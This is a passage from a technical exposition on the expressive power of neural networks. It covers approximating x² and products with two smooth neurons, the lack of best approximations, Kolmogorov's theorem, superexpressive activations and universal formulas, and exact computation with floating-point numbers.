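The GELU is not in Hardy's class, because Φ has no formula in exponentials, logarithms and roots, but a more direct argument rules out sin x. GELU(t) is nearly t for large positive t and nearly 0 for large negative t. Suppose that as x grows, the input to a neuron approaches a line ax + b. If a is not zero, the neuron's output approaches either that line or 0. If a is zero, the output approaches the constant GELU(b). Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the whole network approaches a straight line as x grows, which sin x never does.

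This argument covers the other activations too, but Hardy's theorem is stronger because it still holds when a network multiplies, divides or exponentiates its neurons' outputs. The theorem holds only if every intermediate value is real, because formulas with complex intermediate values can produce sin x from the same operations (Odrzywołek, 2026, *Diversity of EML-type operators*).

### Two neurons that almost square

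The functions x² and xy are out of reach, but only just. Choose a smooth activation σ and a bias b where the second derivative σ″(b) is not zero, and define

q_h(x) = [σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) − 2σ(b)] / (h²σ″(b)).

This is a network with two neurons and a constant. The Taylor series of σ around b shows what it computes. The constant terms cancel, and so do the terms in x and x³, which leaves

q_h(x) = x² + (h²/12)·(σ⁗(b)/σ″(b))·x⁴ + …,

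where σ⁗ is the fourth derivative. As h shrinks, q_h tends to x² on every bounded interval.

For softplus we can take b = 0, where σ″(0) = ¼. At x = 1 and h = 0.1, the network computes

400·[ln(1 + e^0.1) + ln(1 + e^(−0.1)) − 2 ln 2] ≈ 0.999584,

and with h = 0.01 it gives about 0.9999958. The sigmoid needs a nonzero bias, because its second derivative at 0 is zero. Gallon and colleagues use b = −1. The table shows the largest error on the interval from −1 to 1.

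| Activation | Bias b | Output weights, h = 0.1 | Error, h = 0.1 | Output weights, h = 0.01 | Error, h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softplus | 0 | 400 | 0.00042 | 40,000 | 0.0000042 |
| SiLU | 0 | 200 | 0.00083 | 20,000 | 0.0000083 |
| GELU | 0 | about 125 | 0.0017 | about 12,500 | 0.000017 |
| sigmoid | −1 | about 1,100 | 0.0011 | about 110,000 | 0.000011 |

Making h ten times smaller divides the error by about 100 and multiplies the output weights by 100. For softplus, the error is about h²/24 and the output weights are 4/h², so their product stays near 1/6. An error of one billionth therefore requires output weights of about 170 million. The network also subtracts a constant, which is about 555 for h = 0.1 and 55,452 for h = 0.01. Because it is subtracting large, nearly equal numbers, rounding limits how small h can usefully be.

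*DRM Revisited* (2024) proves that two neurons can approximate x² and its derivatives up to a chosen order to within ε on the interval from 0 to 1, with weights no larger than a constant times 1/ε². The approximation becomes inaccurate far outside that interval. The softplus network with h = 0.1 outputs about 96.1 instead of 100 at x = 10, and about 3,446 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, used the same idea for products. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, four neurons are enough:

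xy ≈ [σ(b + h(x + y)) + σ(b − h(x + y)) − σ(b + h(x − y)) − σ(b − h(x − y))] / (4h²σ″(b)).

This time there is no need for a separate constant. With softplus, x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, the result is about 0.41970 for h = 0.1 and 0.419997 for h = 0.01, compared with the true value of 0.42. The output weights are 100 and 10,000 in absolute value, respectively.

Repeating such multiplications gives any polynomial. Lin and colleagues concluded that a network of fixed size can approximate a given polynomial to any accuracy, with slightly more than four neurons for each multiplication. Only the weights grow as the tolerance shrinks. They also proved that with a general smooth activation, a single hidden layer needs at least 2^n neurons to multiply n variables in this way. For ten variables that is 1,024 neurons, whereas a deeper network that does nine pairwise multiplications in successive layers needs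 36, plus some neurons that carry values forward.

### A limit that no network reaches

A set of functions is closed if it contains every limit of its own members. The set of softplus networks with one hidden layer of two neurons is not closed under uniform error on [−1, 1], because it contains every q_h but not their limit, x².

As a result, x² has no best approximation among these networks. Each network has some positive error, and q_h has a smaller one when h is small enough. This class of networks therefore lacks what Petersen and Zech call the best approximation property, which requires that, for every target, at least one network in the class attains the smallest possible error.

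Any sequence of two-neuron networks that approaches x² must have unbounded weights, as q_h does. If the weights stayed within a fixed bound, a subsequence of them would converge to finite values, and by continuity the network with those values would equal x², which is impossible. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved more generally, in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, that if a target has no best approximation, the weights of any sequence of networks that approaches the lowest possible error are unbounded. They proved a similar result for networks that nearly minimize the squared error on larger and larger random samples.

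This limits what training could achieve even in principle. Gallon and colleagues proved that, for some polynomial targets, the weights must grow to infinity in any gradient descent run whose error tends to the lowest possible value. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons and sigmoid, tanh, softplus or several other smooth activations. It doesn't show that real runs approach that value. Lin and colleagues note that gradient descent cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, but that h ≈ 0.1 is already reasonably accurate. The lack of a best approximation is therefore a minor problem for someone who only wants small errors. It matters more to someone who expects the weights to settle at values from which the formula x² can be read. Limiting the size of the weights guarantees that a best network exists, but its error on x² is then greater than zero.

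Girosi and Poggio proved in 1990 that sigmoid networks of a fixed size lack the best approximation property. According to *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020), they claimed that the set of networks should fail to be closed for every nonlinear activation. Petersen and colleagues confirmed this under uniform error for nearly all activations in common use, but they also proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer form a closed set, so the claim was too broad. A small ReLU network with one hidden layer has a nonzero minimum error on x² because it has a limited number of straight pieces, and some choice of weights attains that minimum. Two softplus neurons can make the error arbitrarily small, so they can do better than any fixed number of ReLU neurons in one hidden layer, but no choice of weights is best.

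For mean squared error, ReLU networks with one hidden layer also have a best approximation to every continuous target on a cube. Kassing proved in October 2026 that this fails with two hidden layers. The counterexample is a continuous function on a square, and the networks have two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Away from a strip around the line x₁ = 0, the target is 1 + ReLU(x₂) on the left and 0 on the right. The networks

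ReLU(1 + ReLU(x₂) − t·ReLU(x₁))

descend from one side to the other along a ramp, which becomes steeper as t grows. Kassing chose the target inside the strip so that the squared error of such a ramp is 25/(8t) + 19M/(12t²) greater than that of a sudden jump, where M is a positive constant. A steeper ramp is therefore always better, but the jump itself is out of reach because ReLU networks are continuous. The rest of the proof shows that no other network of this shape does as well as the jump.

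A best fit may not exist, even for a handful of data points. For example, a network with one sigmoid neuron can get arbitrarily close to the values 0, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1, because sigmoid(w(x − ½)) approaches all three as w grows. It can't match them exactly, because every such network is constant, strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so it can't take the same value at −1 and 0 and a different one at 1. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) gives an example for ReLU networks with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and six data points.

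### Squares, powers and sines

The quotient q_h has an error only because the Taylor series of softplus or the sigmoid continues beyond the quadratic term. For the activation t² it stops there, so q_h equals x² for every h, and the weights can stay small. Of course, a single neuron with this activation already computes x². Two neurons compute the product on the whole plane:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

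*Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar identity to multiply D numbers exactly in about log₂ D layers.

The price is universality with one hidden layer, since a single layer of squaring neurons never gets beyond degree 2. More layers remove this limit. For example, ¼(x + 1)² − ¼(x − 1)² = x, so a squaring network can carry x forward next to x² and multiply them in a second hidden layer:

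x³ = ¼(x² + x)² − ¼(x² − x)².

At x = 3 this is (144 − 36)/4 = 27. In the same way, deep enough squaring networks can equal any polynomial exactly. *Qualitative neural network approximation over R and C* (Park and Wojtowytsch, 2022) proves that deep networks with any nonlinear polynomial activation can approximate every polynomial if they are slightly wider than the input. Park and Wojtowytsch believed this was common knowledge among specialists but knew of no published proof.

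When the activation is a higher power, the number of neurons can determine whether a network can equal a function exactly. With the activation t³, two neurons and a constant give x² = [(x + 1)³ − (x − 1)³ − 2]/6. The simpler function x needs three neurons, as in x = [(x + 1)³ + (x − 1)³ − 2x³]/6. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026) proves that a network with the activation t^d and one hidden layer of m < d neurons cannot equal any polynomial of degree 1 to d − m.

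It is possible to have exact squares and universality with one hidden layer. The squared ReLU, ReLU(t)², is not a polynomial, so it satisfies the criterion of Leshno and colleagues, and

x² = ReLU(x)² + ReLU(−x)².

But networks with this activation have no corners, so they can only approximate |x| on an interval around 0. Ordinary ReLU networks can equal |x| but not x².

A single neuron with a sine activation computes sin x, and adding more neurons gives any finite sum of sines and cosines. These sums include some products, such as sin x·sin y = ½cos(x − y) − ½cos(x + y). No sine network equals x² or xy exactly, because sine networks of any depth are analytic and bounded, so the three-step proof above applies to them too.

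### Layers that multiply

Another option is to change the layer instead of the activation. A bilinear layer multiplies two affine maps of its input, so each unit computes (w·x + b)(v·x + c). One unit can compute x² or xy exactly.

Gated layers multiply an affine map by an activation of another affine map, and whether they can multiply two inputs exactly depends on that activation. The original gated linear unit uses the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, the outputs of such layers still grow at most linearly at any depth, and they are analytic, so x² and xy remain impossible. SwiGLU, a gated layer common in large language models, uses the SiLU. Since SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, two units give an exact product:

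xy = SiLU(x)·y + SiLU(−x)·(−y).

For x = 2 and y = 3, the two terms are about 5.285 and 0.715, which sum to 6. A finite stack of SwiGLU layers can equal any polynomial but, by Hardy's theorem, can't equal sin x.

### A square made from reciprocals

An activation can also have a useful operation hidden in it. The softsign function, t/(1 + |t|), is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that looks much like tanh. Yet a softsign network with two hidden layers of two neurons equals x² on the interval from 0 to 1:

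1. The first layer computes p = softsign(x) = x/(x + 1) and q = softsign(x + 1) = (x + 1)/(x + 2). Their difference q − p is 1/((x + 1)(x + 2)).
2. The second layer computes r = softsign(6(q − p) − 1) = 1 − (x + 1)(x + 2)/6 and s = softsign(1 − 2p) = (1 − x)/2.
3. The output is 1 − 6r + 6s = x².

At x = ½, for instance, p = 1/3, q = 3/5, r = 3/8 and s = 1/4, and the output is 1 − 9/4 + 3/2 = ¼.

This works because softsign(t) equals 1 − 1/(1 + t) for t ≥ 0, so the network can compute reciprocals. The reciprocal of a difference of reciprocals can be a quadratic. This result doesn't contradict the proof for smooth networks, because softsign is not analytic at 0. The network follows one formula on the interval and a different one outside it, where its output stays bounded. Rescaling the input gives the same result on any other bounded interval.

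### What the building blocks preserve

Lin and colleagues observe that the functions networks can express exactly must be closed under composition, since each added layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Each impossibility proof in this section relies on a property that every layer preserves. The table lists these properties for networks of any depth.

| Activation or layer | Every network is | x² and xy | sin x | Absolute value |
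|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | piecewise linear | no | no | yes |
| sigmoid, tanh, softplus, GELU, SiLU | analytic, with at most linear growth | no | no | no |
| softsign | piecewise rational, without corners | on bounded regions | no | no |
| t² | a polynomial | yes | no | no |
| squared ReLU | piecewise polynomial, without corners | yes | no | no |
| sine | analytic and bounded | no | yes | no |
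| SwiGLU | analytic, in Hardy's class | yes | no | no |

None of these choices lets a network represent all the targets exactly. Mixing squaring, sine and ReLU neurons does, but the designer has to know or guess in advance which operations the target requires.

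## Can a network of fixed size approximate every function?

With a few specially designed activations, a single architecture can approximate every continuous function on a cube to any accuracy by changing only its weights. Its size depends only on the number of inputs. Most of these constructions start from a 1957 theorem that reduces functions of several variables to functions of one. No fixed number of ReLU, sigmoid or tanh neurons can approximate every continuous function this way, although two softplus neurons can approximate the single function x² to any accuracy. Fixing only the width is a weaker restriction, because the depth can still grow.

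### Kolmogorov's theorem

The thirteenth of the problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 concerns equations of degree seven. Algebra simplifies the general equation to x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0, so a root is a function of the three numbers a, b and c. Hilbert conjectured that no finite composition of continuous functions of two variables gives this function. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold refuted this in 1957, and Kolmogorov proved much more. For every n ≥ 2 there are continuous functions φ_(q,p) of one variable such that every continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube satisfies

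f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ Φ_q(φ_(q,1)(x₁) + … + φ_(q,n)(x_n)), where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1,

for some continuous functions Φ_q of one variable. The two sides are exactly equal. With two inputs, there are ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. The inner functions are the same for every f, and only the outer ones depend on the target. Lorentz later showed that one outer function Φ can replace all the Φ_q, and Sternfeld that 2n + 1 is the smallest possible number of terms.

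For two inputs and a single Φ, the proof goes roughly as follows. Let M be the largest value of |f|.

1. Lay five shifted grids of small blocks over the square, with narrow streets between the blocks. Shift them so that any x lies in a street of at most one grid, and likewise any y. Every point is then inside a block in at least three of the five grids.
2. For each grid q, choose a function φ_q that takes a different rational value on each interval between streets. The number φ_q(x) + √2·φ_q(y) is then constant on each block and different for different blocks, because √2 is irrational. It serves as the block's address. Small adjustments make the addresses in different grids differ too.
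3. Let Φ be M/7 at the addresses of blocks where f is positive, −M/7 where f is negative, and somewhere between the two elsewhere.
4. Where f is at least M/7, three or more of the five terms equal M/7 and the rest are at least −M/7. Their sum is between M/7 and 5M/7, so it differs from f by at most 6M/7. The same bound holds at all other points.
5. Repeat the steps for the remaining error. Every round removes at least a seventh of it, and the functions Φ from all the rounds add up to a continuous function.

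Each round needs a finer grid, but a further argument shows that one set of inner functions can serve all rounds and all targets. These inner functions must be almost flat on ever finer grids, which makes them very irregular. Vitushkin showed that they can't all be continuously differentiable. The outer function can also be jagged, even for a smooth target such as xy, because blocks that are far apart may have similar addresses. If we choose the inner functions for xy alone, both the inner and outer functions can be smooth, as in xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

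### A dispute and some misreadings

Kolmogorov's formula looks like a network with two hidden layers, but its activations change with the target function. Girosi and Poggio argued in 1989 that the theorem is "irrelevant" to neural networks because the inner functions are too rough to be useful and the outer ones do not have a fixed form with adjustable parameters. Kůrková replied in 1991, in *Kolmogorov's Theorem is Relevant*, that sums of sigmoids can approximate all the one-variable functions in the formula, which gives another proof of universal approximation. Girosi and Poggio were right about exact representation, because the formula is no longer exact once ordinary neurons replace Kolmogorov's functions. Kůrková's view has held up better for approximation, since later researchers used the theorem in the same way to extend fixed-size networks from one input to many.

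*Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (Ismailov, 2024) lists errors that recur in papers, including many on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a design for finding formulas named after Kolmogorov's theorem. One error is the claim that addition is the only true operation on several variables. The theorem covers only continuous functions, so it doesn't apply to division, for example. In a separate result, Ismailov extended the theorem to discontinuous functions, but the outer function can then be discontinuous too.

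Other papers state the theorem for any bounded region, although it requires a compact one. The function 1/(xyz) on the open cube 0 < x, y, z < 1 shows the difference, because it has no continuous extension to the closed cube. (Ismailov's printed example is xyz, which does have one.)

Ismailov points out that whether a network needs more neurons as the tolerance shrinks depends on the activation and the number of inputs. Many authors write that it always does, which misreads universal approximation. With one input, a single neuron can be enough. With two or more inputs and one hidden layer, no continuous activation makes a fixed number of neurons universal, but with two hidden layers some activations do.

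### A library inside one activation

The single neuron works because its activation already contains an approximation to every target. There are only countably many polynomials with rational coefficients, so we can list them as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Define σ to follow p₁ on the interval from 1 to 2, p₂ from 3 to 4, p₃ from 5 to 6, and join the pieces smoothly. Then

σ(x + 2m − 1) = p_m(x) for every x from 0 to 1.

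These polynomials are dense in the continuous functions, so for any continuous target and any tolerance, some bias 2m − 1 selects a polynomial within that tolerance. The polynomial x² is on the list, so one neuron equals it exactly on this interval. The neuron can only approximate sin x, unless sin x is also written into one of the gaps.

The bias identifies a polynomial by its position in a list. The list includes 10³³ polynomials of degree at most 10 whose coefficients are multiples of 0.001 from 0 to 0.999, so for most of them the bias has more than 30 digits.

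Maiorov and Pinkus built the first activation of this kind in 1999. It is analytic, always increases, and levels off at 0 and 1, so it has all the standard properties of a sigmoid. They used Kolmogorov's theorem to show that expressions of the form

Σ d_i σ(Σ c_ij σ(w_ij·x + θ_ij) + γ_i), with i from 1 to 6d + 3 and j from 1 to 3d,

approximate every continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy. However, nobody has a closed formula for their activation. Petersen and Zech give a simpler version that joins the polynomials with straight segments and needs on the order of d² neurons.

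Published counts of the neurons in such networks differ. Ismailov gives 9d + 3 for the network of Maiorov and Pinkus, but the inner weights in the formula depend on the outer index i, so each of the 6d + 3 outer neurons has its own 3d inner neurons. Counting every neuron gives (3d + 1)(6d + 3), which is 105 for two inputs instead of 21. Ismailov's figure of 3d + 2 for a later construction has the same problem, as does his conjectured minimum of 3d + 1.

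### A function in the digits of one number

The library can also be in a weight instead of the activation. Take x² at the ten points 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, where its values are 0.00, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36, 0.49, 0.64 and 0.81. Write their decimals one after another to make a single number:

α = 0.00 01 04 09 16 25 36 49 64 81.

To find the value for an input x with 0 ≤ x < 1:

1. Compute k = ⌊10x⌋, where ⌊t⌋ is t rounded down to a whole number. For x = 0.73, k is 7.
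2. Multiply α by 100^k, which moves the decimal point 2k places to the right. For k = 7 this gives 10,409,162,536.496481.
3. Subtract the whole part. The result is 0.496481, which agrees with the stored value 0.49 to two decimals.

The last step works because the fractional part t − ⌊t⌋ is periodic, so the digits before the decimal point have no effect. Three neurons, two that round down and one that computes a power of ten, are enough for the whole procedure if the output can also use the power of ten directly.

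The true value at 0.73 is 0.5329, so this first attempt is crude. With K points and D digits for each, the error is at most 2/K + 10^(−D), and increasing K or D changes only the weights. The table compares this method with the staircase of step neurons from the proof of universal approximation.

| Maximum error for x² | Neurons in the staircase | Neurons in the lookup network | Digits in α |
|---|---|---|---|
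| 0.01 | 200 | 3 | 750 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2,000,000 | 3 | 17.5 million |

The same three neurons can approximate any other continuous function with values between 0 and 1 if we change the weights. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, stores drawings of animals, a recording of the words "Hello world" and small color images in this way. Each is a single number α, and the formula

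sin²(2^(kτ)·arcsin √α)

returns the k-th value to about τ binary digits. The factor 2^(kτ) shifts the digits, and the periodic sin² discards the ones in front. A thousand values at eight bits each require about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula has one parameter and is differentiable, but Boué shows that it can't predict how a time series continues, because α contains no information about values that nobody stored in it.

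In *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) store the target function's values on a grid as remainders of one whole number. For example, 485 leaves the remainders 1, 4 and 9 when divided by 11, 13 and 17, so it stores the squares of 1, 2 and 3. By the Chinese remainder theorem, such a number exists for any list of remainders if no two divisors share a factor and each remainder is smaller than its divisor. Their network for d inputs has four hidden layers of at most max(d, 4) neurons. For targets of limited steepness and an error of ε, its largest weight needs at most on the order of ε^(−2d)·log(1/ε) bits. Writing the values one after another takes only about ε^(−d)·log(1/ε) bits, because there are on the order of ε^(−d) grid cells.

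A specially designed activation can make the network even smaller. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) uses one that rounds negative inputs down and extracts digits from nonnegative ones. For d inputs, the network needs d + 1 neurons: one per input to find the grid cell, and one more to decode the value from a stored integer. Ismailov's conjecture that networks need at least 3d + 1 neurons can therefore hold only for continuous activations.

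### Simple activations and long journeys

Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, calls a finite set of activations superexpressive if, for each number of inputs, some fixed architecture using them approximates every continuous function on the cube. He proved that the sine and its inverse, the arcsine, form such a set. So do rounding down and any analytic function that is not a polynomial. With rounding, the network again starts by turning x into a cell number k, but it then reads out the value differently:

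1. Use the analytic function to assign a number a_k to each cell. For a suitable weight, a₁, …, a_N are rationally independent, which means that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are.
2. Multiply a_k by a weight s and take the fractional part.

As s grows, the N fractional parts trace a straight path through an N-dimensional cube, and each time the path leaves through one face, it re-enters through the opposite one. By a theorem of Kronecker, the path eventually passes arbitrarily close to every point of the cube, so for any list of N values between 0 and 1, some s gives fractional parts as close to those values as desired.

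Suppose there are two cells with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = √2, and the target values are 0.3 and 0.8. At s = 13.3, the fractional parts of s and s√2 are 0.3 and about 0.809. At s = 153.3, they are 0.3 and about 0.799. Good values of s quickly become rare as the number of cells grows. With ten cells, only about one value of s in 10¹⁷ brings every fractional part within 0.01 of its target. Yarotsky notes that finding s is therefore practically infeasible even for fairly small N.

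Sine and arcsine are continuous, so they can't round exactly. The function x + arcsin(sin πx)/π is a staircase with ramps between its flat steps, and the lookup gives wrong values on the ramps. Yarotsky therefore writes the target as a sum of four functions, each zero on the ramps of its own shifted staircase. Multiplying each lookup by a function that is zero on its ramps removes the wrong values, and a few sine neurons can approximate the multiplication.

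Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, needed only one continuous activation, a triangular wave with period 2 for positive inputs and the softsign function for negative ones. The wave provides both the staircase and the periodic readout. The softsign again provides reciprocals, so that the network can compute w/(π + k) for cell k. They proved that, for any list of K numbers between 0 and 1, some choice of the single weight w brings the values of the wave at w/(π + 1), …, w/(π + K) arbitrarily close to that list. For one input, the network has five hidden layers of width 36. For d inputs, a construction based on Kolmogorov's theorem has 11 hidden layers of width 36d(2d + 1), so ten inputs require a width of 7,560.

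Although these networks can't equal every continuous function, Shen and colleagues showed that with one more layer they can compute some classifications exactly. If the classes occupy separate compact sets and have rational labels, a staircase function can round an approximate label to the correct one. In *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2026) showed that fixed-size networks with the same activation can approximate a function and its first derivatives together if its second derivatives are bounded. The width in their theorem grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

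### Why ordinary activations fail

With ordinary activations, a network of fixed size cannot approximate every function because it can change sign only a limited number of times. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard way to express this limit. A family of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling each point plus or minus, some function in the family is positive at all the plus points and negative at all the minus points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

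For example, the functions ax + b shatter any two different points on a line. They can't shatter three, because none of them can be positive, then negative, then positive at three points in order. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. More generally, if every function in a family of one-variable functions changes sign at most Z times, the family can't shatter Z + 2 points, because alternating labels would require Z + 1 sign changes.

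A superexpressive family must have infinite VC dimension, because it can approximate a zigzag with any chosen signs at any finite set of points. A network with one hidden layer of ten sigmoid neurons is not superexpressive. By the bound used earlier for sin x, it has at most 1,023 zeros unless it is zero everywhere. The function sin(1025πx) changes sign 1,024 times between 0 and 1, so no choice of weights lets the network approximate it with a maximum error below 1.

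For deeper networks, Yarotsky used Khovanskii's theorem on Pfaffian functions. These functions are built in a chain, where each function's derivatives are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the earlier functions in the chain. The sigmoid s qualifies because its derivative is s(1 − s). The theorem bounds the number of isolated zeros in terms of the chain's length and the polynomials' degrees, whatever their coefficients. A network's weights affect only the coefficients, so the bound depends only on the architecture. The result also covers activations made of finitely many Pfaffian pieces, such as the ReLU. A fixed-size network therefore cannot approximate every function if it uses a finite combination of the usual activations without a sine or cosine.

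This limit does not apply to a single sine neuron, because increasing its weight ω gives sin(ωx) as many zeros as we like. It does apply if the inputs to the sine stay within a fixed range. The activation of Maiorov and Pinkus never decreases and looks like a sigmoid, but the limit does not apply to it either, because it contains infinitely many polynomials and so can't be made of finitely many Pfaffian pieces.

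### Universal formulas

Fixed-size approximation is older than these networks. In 1986, Boshernitzan proved that the formula

y(x) = ∫ [bd/(1 + d² − cos(bt))]·cos(e^t) dt + c, with t running from 0 to x + a,

can approximate every continuous function on any closed, bounded interval by varying only a, b, c and d > 0. When d is small, the fraction is close to zero except at narrow peaks, each with an area of about 4.4. The integral is therefore nearly a staircase that moves up or down by about 4.4·cos(e^t) at each peak. The parameters a and b determine where the peaks fall, and hence the sizes of the steps.

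Yarotsky (2023), in *Structure of universal formulas*, distinguished infinite VC dimension from two stronger properties: approximating any values at any finite set of points, and approximating every continuous function on the whole interval. Only formulas with the last property are universal. The table shows which of these properties several fixed-size families have.

| Family | Infinite VC dimension | Any finite data set | Whole interval |
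|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid or tanh network | no | no | no |
| One hidden layer of sine neurons | yes | no | no |
| c·sin(ω·e^(bx) + h) | yes | yes | no |
| Two hidden layers of sine neurons, with one neuron in the second | yes | yes | no |
| Yarotsky's sine and arcsine network | yes | yes | yes |
| Boshernitzan's formula | yes | yes | yes |

A single sine neuron shows the difference between the first two properties. It shatters arbitrarily large sets, but never five equally spaced points. Let g₁, …, g₅ be the values of c·sin(ωx + h) at points a distance v apart. Any three neighboring values satisfy g_(k−1) + g_(k+1) = 2cos(ωv)·g_k. If the signs were +, +, +, −, +, cos(ωv) would have to be positive for the first three values and negative for the last three, so this pattern is impossible. With more sine neurons in the same layer, the output values satisfy more complicated equations of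 this kind. Yarotsky proved that such equations exist for any fixed-size network in which each path from input to output passes through at most one sine, sigmoid or tanh neuron and all other neurons are piecewise polynomial, like the ReLU.

Putting a non-polynomial function inside the sine removes these constraints. The family c·sin(ω·e^(bx) + h), with b between −1 and 1, can match any finite sample of x² as closely as we like. But on the whole interval it can approximate only its own members, straight lines, single exponentials plus a constant, and ordinary sine waves, so a near-perfect fit to a million samples of x² can still be far from x² between them. Yarotsky calls the class of such families "especially dangerous" for generalization. He conjectures that it includes all fixed-size networks with only sine neurons and more than one hidden layer, but has proved this only for two hidden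 layers with a single neuron in the second.

### The information is in the constants

A universal formula is short only if we don't count the digits of its constants. Suppose it has p parameters of B bits each. There are at most 2^(pB) settings, so the formula can produce at most that many different functions. If it must approximate any list of N values between −M and M to within ε, then, as Yarotsky notes,

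N·log₂(M/ε) ≤ pB.

Boshernitzan's formula with four 64-bit parameters has 256 bits, so it can match arbitrary values at no more than 38 points to an accuracy of one part in a hundred.

Shen and colleagues call this problem the "curse of memory". They note that a larger network can use smaller weights, because two neurons in a row can each multiply by √a instead of one multiplying by a. Repeating this reduces the size of the weights exponentially while the network grows only linearly. In their experiments, replacing the ReLU with their activation improved the results. The existence proof doesn't explain this improvement, since it uses weights chosen to store the target's values.

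Fitting a target with a universal formula therefore gives little evidence about whether the target has a simple formula. Universal formulas fit x² and a list of random numbers in the same way, and a smaller tolerance requires new constants with more digits, whereas the formula x² is exact everywhere and needs no such constants. Boué concludes that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity and recommends minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to write down both the model and its errors. By that measure, a lookup formula for x² is about as long as a table of its values, and x² is far shorter than either.

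## What can networks compute exactly when numbers have finitely many digits?

The results about x², xy and sin x assume real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers use a finite set of numbers and round after every operation, so a network running on a computer has to be correct at only finitely many inputs. With most common activations, it can exactly match the rounded version of any function, though perhaps only by storing a table of answers. If inputs can be strings of digits of any length, no finite table is enough, and what a network can compute depends on whether its depth can grow with the length of the string.

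### Numbers in sixteen bits

A floating-point number, or float, is a number written in a binary form of scientific notation, with a sign, a limited number of digits and a power of two. The common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits after the leading 1. Its largest number is 65,504 and its smallest positive number is 2^(−24), or about 0.00000006. Larger floats are farther apart. Neighbors differ by 1/2048 between ½ and 1, and by 1 between 1,024 and 2,048.

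When the exact result of an addition or multiplication is not a float, the computer rounds it to the nearest float. Results that are too large become infinity, and undefined results, such as infinity minus infinity, become a special value called NaN ("not a number").

The rounded version of a function f maps each float x to the float nearest f(x). For example, the float nearest 0.3 is 1229/4096. Its square is about 0.0900293, and the float nearest to that is 1475/16384, or about 0.0900269. The rounded square approximates x² poorly at the extremes. It is 0 for every x closer to zero than about 0.00017, and infinite for every x of 256 or more.

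The 16-bit format has 30,721 floats from −1 to 1. In exact arithmetic, a network with one neuron per point can match any values at that many points, as Hornik and colleagues showed. But rounding also affects the network's own calculations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, illustrate this with the network

½·[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)],

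which computes the smaller of two positive real numbers. For x = 1 and y = 1/4096 in 16-bit arithmetic, x + y and x − y both round to 1, so the output is 0 instead of 1/4096.

### Equal at every float

Despite such errors, Hwang and colleagues proved that for every function f of d inputs, continuous or not, some floating-point network equals the rounded version of f at every float in the cube [−1, 1]^d. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations*, had already obtained results of this kind for ReLU and step activations. The 2025 theorem covers every activation σ that meets three conditions:

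- σ outputs exactly 0 at one float and a value of moderate size at another (between about 0.00024 and 1.25 in absolute value, in the 16-bit format). At the floats in between, its outputs lie between these two values.
- There are two neighboring floats of moderate size between which σ strictly rises, with no higher output anywhere to their left and no lower output anywhere to their right. A strict fall works in the same way.
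- σ does not change too steeply away from these two floats.

The correctly rounded versions of ReLU, GELU, softplus, sigmoid and tanh all qualify. Over the real numbers, the sigmoid is never 0, but sigmoid(−20) is about 2 × 10^(−9), which rounds to 0.

Even the identity function σ(t) = t satisfies all the conditions, so σ doesn't have to be nonlinear. A network with this activation is an affine map over the real numbers, but rounding makes it nonlinear with floats. For example, a hidden neuron can compute x + 1024 and the output layer can subtract 1024. In the 16-bit format, the first sum rounds to a whole number, so the network outputs 0 for x = 0.3 and 1 for x = 0.7. On the interval from 0 to 1, the network is a step function, the building block of the staircase proof.

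Networks can also be universal over the real numbers but not in floating-point arithmetic. An activation that is constant over the entire range of the floats and rises only beyond it is not a polynomial, so by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues its networks are universal over the real numbers. In floating-point arithmetic they are useless, because no finite input reaches the part where the activation changes. So with floats, whether an activation is a polynomial does not determine whether its networks are universal.

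Hwang and colleagues conclude from the identity case that every program that always halts and turns finite floats into finite or infinite ones can be replaced by a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications that gives the same outputs. This holds even if the program uses loops and branches.

Their theorem also covers interval analysis, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each neuron when the input can be anywhere in a box. These bounds are usually too wide, but for the networks in the theorem they are exactly the smallest and largest values of the rounded target on every box. So if an ideal image classifier is unaffected by small changes to its input, some network makes the same predictions, and interval analysis can prove that this network is equally robust. A lack of expressivity therefore can't explain why, when the paper appeared, the best provably robust networks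 were below 63% accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, while ordinary ones were above 99%.

### Any order of addition

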